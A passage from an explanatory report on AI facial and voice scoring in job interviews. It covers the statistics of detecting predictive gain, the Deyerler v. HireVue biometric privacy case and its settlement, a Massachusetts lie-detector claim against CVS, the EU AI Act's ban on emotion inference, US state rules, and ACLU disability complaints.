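| Liff and colleagues | yes | yes | used words only | score gaps, but not accuracy | 1,124 |
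| HireVue's 2020 research | yes, by its account | unknown | yes | unknown | unknown |

The number of people matters more than it may seem. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, and they accept a result only if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20. For a single added score, the number of people needed is roughly

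N = 7.85 × (1 − R²) ÷ gain

where R² is the share of variance that the fuller model explains, the gain is how much of that share the new score adds, and 7.85 follows from the two conventions.

If candidates' words explain 9 percent of the variance in performance and adding facial data raises that to 10 percent, a study needs about 710 people (7.85 × 0.90 ÷ 0.01) to detect the gain reliably. If the words have the 0.24 correlation with performance that Liff and colleagues found, it needs about 730. A company with 300 phone agents would have less than an even chance of noticing this gain, so a custom model built on 300 people could keep or drop facial data more or less by chance. The 1,124 people in HireVue's published study would have been enough.

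HireVue's January 2021 figure for a typical model implied a gain of only about 0.02 percentage points. A study would need about 32,000 people with known job performance to detect a gain that small. HireVue may have seen that the gain was tiny, but it could hardly have shown that it differed from zero.

Employers don't need to settle that. If a test of 800 people shows no gain, the true gain is probably below one point, and even a full point is worth little. If half of all applicants would succeed and an employer hires the top tenth, a one-point gain would raise the share of successful hires from about 71 percent to about 72. The employer would have to weigh that one extra good hire in a hundred against any resulting gap in pass rates, such as the fall from 0.87 to 0.76 that Booth and colleagues measured.

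## 2022 to 2026: lawsuits and legal bans after the withdrawal

HireVue still faced claims over interviews it had scored before its January 2021 announcement. Kristen Deyerler of Cook County, Illinois, had applied in about September 2019 for a job at the tutoring company Varsity Tutors, which used HireVue's platform. She sued HireVue on 27 January 2022. Her lawyers' complaint, Gerbie, Kingsbury and Heldut's *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), alleges that the software extracted the geometry of her face to produce a score and that she never agreed to this in writing. As evidence that faces affected scores, the lawyers cited the 29 percent figure from The Washington Post's article.

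### What the biometric law requires

Deyerler sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a 2008 law that covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "hand or face geometry". According to *Class Action Targeting Video Interview Technology Reminds Employers of Testing Risks* (Willner and Murphy, 2022), before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, state in writing the purpose and how long it will keep the data, and get a written release. A company that holds such data must also publish a schedule for destroying it, and may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it.

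A person whose rights a company violates can recover $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. If the company acted intentionally or recklessly, the minimum is $5,000. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in January 2019, in a case about a theme park that took a teenager's thumbprint, that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

That ruling removed the hardest part of the case against facial scoring, which was proving harm. EPIC's 2019 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission had depended on evidence of injury that only HireVue and its clients held. An applicant who sues for discrimination usually needs figures on how many people in each group passed. Deyerler only had to show that HireVue had scanned her face without a release.

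AIVIA, the Illinois law on video interviews, posed much less risk to vendors than BIPA, because its duties fall on employers and applicants cannot sue under it. AIVIA also took effect a few months after Deyerler's interview. BIPA applies to any private company that collects biometric data, including a software vendor in Utah that the applicant never chose to deal with.

According to the complaint, a company could comply with "a single, signed sheet of paper". That is nearly true, since HireVue could have put the notice and the release on the screen before the first question. Under BIPA's consent rule, a vendor could owe millions of dollars if it had no signed releases and would owe nothing if every applicant had signed one, whether or not its facial score predicted anything.

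### HireVue's defences

Deyerler sued HireVue in a Cook County court, and the case moved to federal court in March 2022. Five more Illinois residents joined it. HireVue asked Judge Jeremy Daniel to dismiss the whole case. On 26 February 2024, he dismissed one of the four claims and let the other three continue (*Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024).

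HireVue first argued that an Illinois court had no power over a Utah company that didn't market to Illinois residents. A former senior vice president stated that the software had scored only one of the six plaintiffs, Max Ellithorpe. He had interviewed with Health Care Service Corporation, a Chicago insurer that operates Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Illinois. The judge held that the court had jurisdiction because HireVue had knowingly sold the software to one company headquartered in Illinois, which used it on an applicant there.

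If HireVue's account is right, Deyerler's interview was never scored, although the case bears her name. She had no way of finding out. The judge considered HireVue's evidence when deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over the company, but he was not allowed to use it when deciding whether the claims could proceed. There he had to assume that all the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

HireVue also argued that AIVIA displaced BIPA, because a specific law overrides a general one when the two conflict. That would have left applicants with only AIVIA, which they could not enforce. Judge Daniel found no conflict, because an employer and its vendor can obey both laws at once, and nothing in AIVIA suggests that the legislature meant to repeal part of BIPA or limit the right to sue.

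HireVue also argued that BIPA's exemption for financial institutions covered it because it had contracts with health insurers, and applying the law to HireVue would in practice apply it to them. The judge called this argument "apparently novel" and declined to decide it so early in the case.

The judge dismissed the claim that HireVue had unlawfully profited from biometric data. Consent is no defence to that part of BIPA, so a broad reading could have made it illegal to sell facial scoring in Illinois. He read it narrowly, reasoning that HireVue's clients paid for software and that the plaintiffs had not explained how the company profited from the data itself or how that harmed them. The surviving claims concerned consent, the missing deletion policy, and the allegation that HireVue had passed the data to outside storage companies.

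### Whether measuring a smile is a scan of face geometry

HireVue also argued that the plaintiffs had not described a "biometric identifier". Judge Daniel answered that the law lists face geometry, and that alleging HireVue collected it was enough at that stage.

Whether BIPA covered the data the software recorded was a harder question. A program that detects smiles usually starts by locating points on the face and measuring the distances between them, which is geometry in the ordinary sense. But the word "identifier" suggests data that could single out one person, and a record that someone's lip corners rose by three millimetres could not do that. In June 2024 a federal appeals court in California held, in a case against Meta, that BIPA does not cover face measurements that cannot identify anyone. That court's rulings do not bind courts in Illinois.

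Judge Daniel cited a 2022 decision that gave the plaintiffs some support. In it, another judge of the same court let a BIPA claim proceed against Brainshark, whose software analysed the facial features of salespeople in videos. In November 2025 Judge Daniel also refused to dismiss a revised version of the complaint against HireVue. Neither ruling settled the question, because both came before anyone had presented evidence about what the software stored.

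EPIC had called HireVue's distinction between recognising a face and analysing it deceptive. In a BIPA case, the same distinction was one of the company's better defences. A trial would have tested it, but the two sides agreed to end the federal case on 20 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported that three applicants remained as plaintiffs by then.

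### One payment per scan or per person

HireVue's potential liability depended on how courts counted violations. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against White Castle, a hamburger chain whose staff scanned their fingerprints at work, holding that every scan was a separate violation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*, White Castle had warned that this could mean "annihilative liability". An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 working days a year could claim $500,000 for that year at the lower rate of $1,000 per violation. The court noted that judges could award less, but few companies wanted to rely on that.

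The legislature amended the law, effective 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly takes the same biometric data from the same person by the same method, without the required notice and consent, now commits a single violation. The amendment also allows electronic signatures on releases, which suits online interviews.

The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending lawsuits such as Deyerler's. Under Illinois law, a change in procedure or remedies can apply to pending cases, but a change in substantive rights and duties generally cannot. Federal trial judges in Illinois had unanimously treated the amendment as substantive, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overruled three of those decisions in a case against the Union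 Pacific railroad. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages a plaintiff could win, not the standards of liability, as ISBA's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) summarises.

If 10,000 people in Illinois each recorded six answers and a court counted each answer as a scan, a vendor could owe $60 million for negligence or $300 million for recklessness under the White Castle rule. Under the amendment, which counts each person once, it could owe $10 million or $50 million. A plaintiff might still claim twice if the software measured both face and voice, because the amendment covers only repeated collection of the same data by the same method.

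Illinois state courts are free to disagree with a federal court's ruling on an Illinois law, although Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expected the ruling to reduce settlements anyway. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* raises the possibility that it may also push BIPA cases back into state courts. Federal courts can generally hear a class action of this kind only if more than $5 million is at stake, and at $1,000 a person that now takes more than 5,000 people.

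### The settlement in Lake County

After the federal case ended, HireVue agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle the claims in state court in Lake County, Illinois. The court gave preliminary approval on 25 June 2026. The parties had dropped the federal case ten weeks before the Seventh Circuit's ruling changed the law on damages in HireVue's favour, so they may already have been close to agreeing on an amount.

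The settlement covers people who completed an interview using one of the disputed models in Illinois between 27 January 2017 and 25 June 2026. The first date is exactly five years before Deyerler sued, which matches the time limit for BIPA claims. The second is the date of preliminary approval, which Open Class Actions explains is a procedural marker. It is not evidence that HireVue was still scoring faces in 2026, and the company says it had retired all the disputed models by February 2023.

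Each person with a valid claim gets an equal share, which the notice to class members estimated at about $150. The lawyers may ask for up to a third of the fund, and the three class representatives for up to $6,000 each. That would leave less than $2.5 million, enough to pay $150 to roughly 16,500 people before administrative costs. At the legal rate for a negligent violation, they could have claimed $16.5 million, so HireVue is paying less than a quarter of what it might have owed if it had lost. The discount partly reflects both sides' uncertainty about the meaning of "face geometry". HireVue also avoided years of legal costs by settling.

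To run the settlement, HireVue had to search its records for interviews that had probably used the disputed models. The administrator emailed those applicants a login and a PIN. For many of them, this must have been the first time anyone told them individually that software had probably assessed their face or voice. Applicants whom the search missed could still file a claim, but only with a copy of their original invitation or confirmation email, which someone who applied in 2018 might well have deleted.

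HireVue denies collecting biometric data covered by BIPA and denies breaking the law. It did not admit wrongdoing in the settlement, and no court has found a violation. Judge Daniel Jasica was due to consider final approval of the settlement on 28 October 2026, and the outcome has not been widely reported.

The suit came too late to explain HireVue's decision in early 2020 to stop building facial models, but BIPA, the law behind it, was already in force. Around the same time, in January 2020, Facebook announced that it would pay $550 million to settle a BIPA case over its scanning of users' photographs, a sum it later raised to $650 million. HireVue did not mention BIPA in its public explanation, so there is no direct evidence that the law influenced its decision, though any lawyer advising a company that measured faces in Illinois would have known of the Facebook case.

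### CVS and the lie detector law

In 2023 Brendan Baker filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts against an employer, the pharmacy chain CVS, under an older law. He had recorded a HireVue interview when he applied for a job there in 2021, and he alleged that CVS had in effect given him a lie detector test. The interview included questions such as what integrity meant to him, and he said software had analysed his facial expressions, eye contact and voice to help judge his honesty.

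Massachusetts forbids employers to make applicants take a lie detector test and requires every job application to include a notice saying so. The law was plainly written with polygraphs in mind, but its definition covers any device, instrument or written examination whose results are used to help detect deception or give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty.

CVS asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Baker had suffered no real injury from the missing notice. In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris refused, ruling that the claim was plausible enough to continue. The parties settled privately later that year, and no court went on to decide whether a scored video interview is a lie detector test.

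The CVS case matters for software that no longer analyzes faces, because a model that rates integrity from a transcript is arguably still an instrument for forming an opinion about someone's honesty. Much would depend on how the vendor describes the score. "Dependability" is further from honesty than "integrity" is, though a vendor could use nearly the same questions for both. An employer can avoid this legal risk by asking structured questions about the work itself and leaving out integrity scores.

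### The European ban on inferring emotions

None of these American laws stops an employer from scoring faces if it gets the right consent. But since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a job applicant consents. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

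The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, interpret the article's term "workplace" broadly enough to include recruitment, even though applicants are not yet in the workplace. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, but an employer would take a large risk by assuming that applicants are excluded. The Commission also interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. For example, an employer can't use the safety exception to monitor staff stress in general, and it's hard to think of a medical reason for reading an applicant's mood in a sales interview.

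According to the guidelines, the ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving, but not emotions detected in written text. HireVue's current interview models work from a transcript, so they would be outside the ban even if they judged an applicant's enthusiasm. Retorio relies on an exemption for detecting an obvious expression such as a smile, but that exemption applies only if the software does not infer an emotion from the expression.

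The wording of the ban on emotion recognition does not cover systems that score personality directly from facial movements. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions", and its examples include happiness, anger, embarrassment, contempt and excitement. Dependability and extraversion are lasting traits, not emotions. A separate ban on sorting people by their biometric data covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, but not personality.

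This is odd because the Act's preamble justifies the emotion ban partly by the weak scientific basis for reading emotions from faces, and the basis for reading personality from faces is no stronger, judging by the mock interviews that Hickman and colleagues studied. A vendor could therefore comply by dropping the emotion labels and keeping a personality score that is just as hard to justify.

The Act's ban on inferring emotions covers many personality scores in practice, because they use emotion as an intermediate step, and that step is illegal however the vendor labels the final number. HireVue's 2019 software was meant to gauge applicants' excitement, which is on the Act's list of emotions, so that part of the product would be illegal in Europe today. Interviewer.AI describes a sociability score that includes "Emotion", and that score would be difficult to defend if an employer used it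 for a job in Europe.

Software that avoids the EU AI Act's emotion ban still counts as high-risk because it evaluates job candidates. High-risk systems need documentation, human oversight, suitable training data and a declared level of accuracy, though a vendor could still declare only how accurately its software detects facial movements. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, without changing the emotion ban.

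### State and city rules in the United States

American states have moved towards rules on any automated hiring tool, whatever it measures.

| Rule | In force | What it asks of facial scoring | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA (Illinois) | 2008, with damages limited since August 2024 | written notice and release, published deletion policy | applicants, in court |
| AIVIA (Illinois) | January 2020 | notice, explanation and consent | no agency named |
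| Local Law 144 (New York City) | enforced since July 2023 | yearly bias audit, published summary, notice | the city |
| Civil Rights Council regulations (California) | October 2025 | no unjustified discriminatory effect, records kept for four years | state agency, then applicants in court |
| Human Rights Act amendment (Illinois) | January 2026 | notice, no discriminatory effect | state agency, then applicants in court |

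California's regulations address facial analysis most directly. They list the analysis of facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews as an example of an automated decision system. They also state that a tool that analyses an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability, among other characteristics. An employer can cite its bias testing as part of its defence, and the quality of that testing matters. Separate state privacy rules, with compliance due from January 2027, will give people the right to be notified of automated decisions and, in many cases, to opt out of them.

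New York City's law requires more paperwork but applies to fewer employers. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that describes the score as one input among several, as HireVue has long described its scores, can conclude that the law doesn't apply. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective.

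The Illinois amendment fills a gap in AIVIA by forbidding employers to use AI in recruitment or hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, even unintentionally. It also amends a law that individuals can enforce. Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and left enforcement to the attorney general. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026, so the original text is not a reliable guide to what Colorado employers must do now.

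Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but they leave enforcement to the state attorney general, so vendors there do not face class actions like those in Illinois.

Federal discrimination law is less specific about faces, but it may restrict facial scoring more than any rule except the European ban. Willner and Murphy explain that Title VII lets an employer justify a test with an unequal effect if the test reasonably measures job performance and is the least discriminatory alternative. An employer that scored words, voices and faces together would have to explain why it had not scored the words alone. An applicant's lawyer could cite Booth and colleagues' study of mock interviews, in which the words-only model was about as accurate as the combined one and passed men and women at more equal rates. Federal agencies are retreating from such cases, so applicants and state agencies would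 have to bring them.

### Two complaints about disabled applicants

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado and its partners complained to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC about HireVue and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. They acted for a deaf Indigenous woman, identified only as D.K., who worked for Intuit. When she applied for a promotion, Intuit asked her to record a HireVue interview.

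According to the complaint, D.K. asked for human-written captions and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and her feedback advised her to practise "active listening". The complaint argued that automatic speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and people with different accents, so a score based on it would disadvantage her because of both her deafness and her accent.

Both companies denied the allegations. HireVue's chief executive said Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in that interview. If that is true, the case is mainly about captions and how an employer treats a deaf applicant. Scores that depend on a transcript still have the weakness described in the complaint.

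In the second complaint, filed on 6 October 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California branch asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. According to ACLU (2026), the company claims that its Emotify test measures emotional intelligence, partly by having applicants match other people's facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

The ACLU's main argument is that Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and may screen out qualified people who have them. The Americans with Disabilities Act and California law both bar employers from requiring a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. If Emotify works as a diagnostic test, an employer that gives it to applicants early in the process could break both laws, even if the employer never looks for a diagnosis. The ACLU's argument is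 helped by California's 2025 regulations, under which a test, puzzle or game may count as a medical inquiry if it draws out information about a disability.

Criteria's strongest answer would be evidence that the test predicts performance in jobs that involve reading people, such as nursing or sales. That evidence might justify using the test for those jobs after a conditional offer, but it would be less help in defending its use on every applicant for a warehouse job.

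Emotify also depends on each face having a correct reading, since the test must mark some answers wrong. The review by Barrett and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. An applicant who reads a gasping face as a threat, as Trobriand Islanders did, might lose marks for an answer that would be normal at home. The ACLU's complaint covers race as well as disability and sex. The ACLU also objects to Criteria's AI video interviews, arguing that they may perform worse for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.
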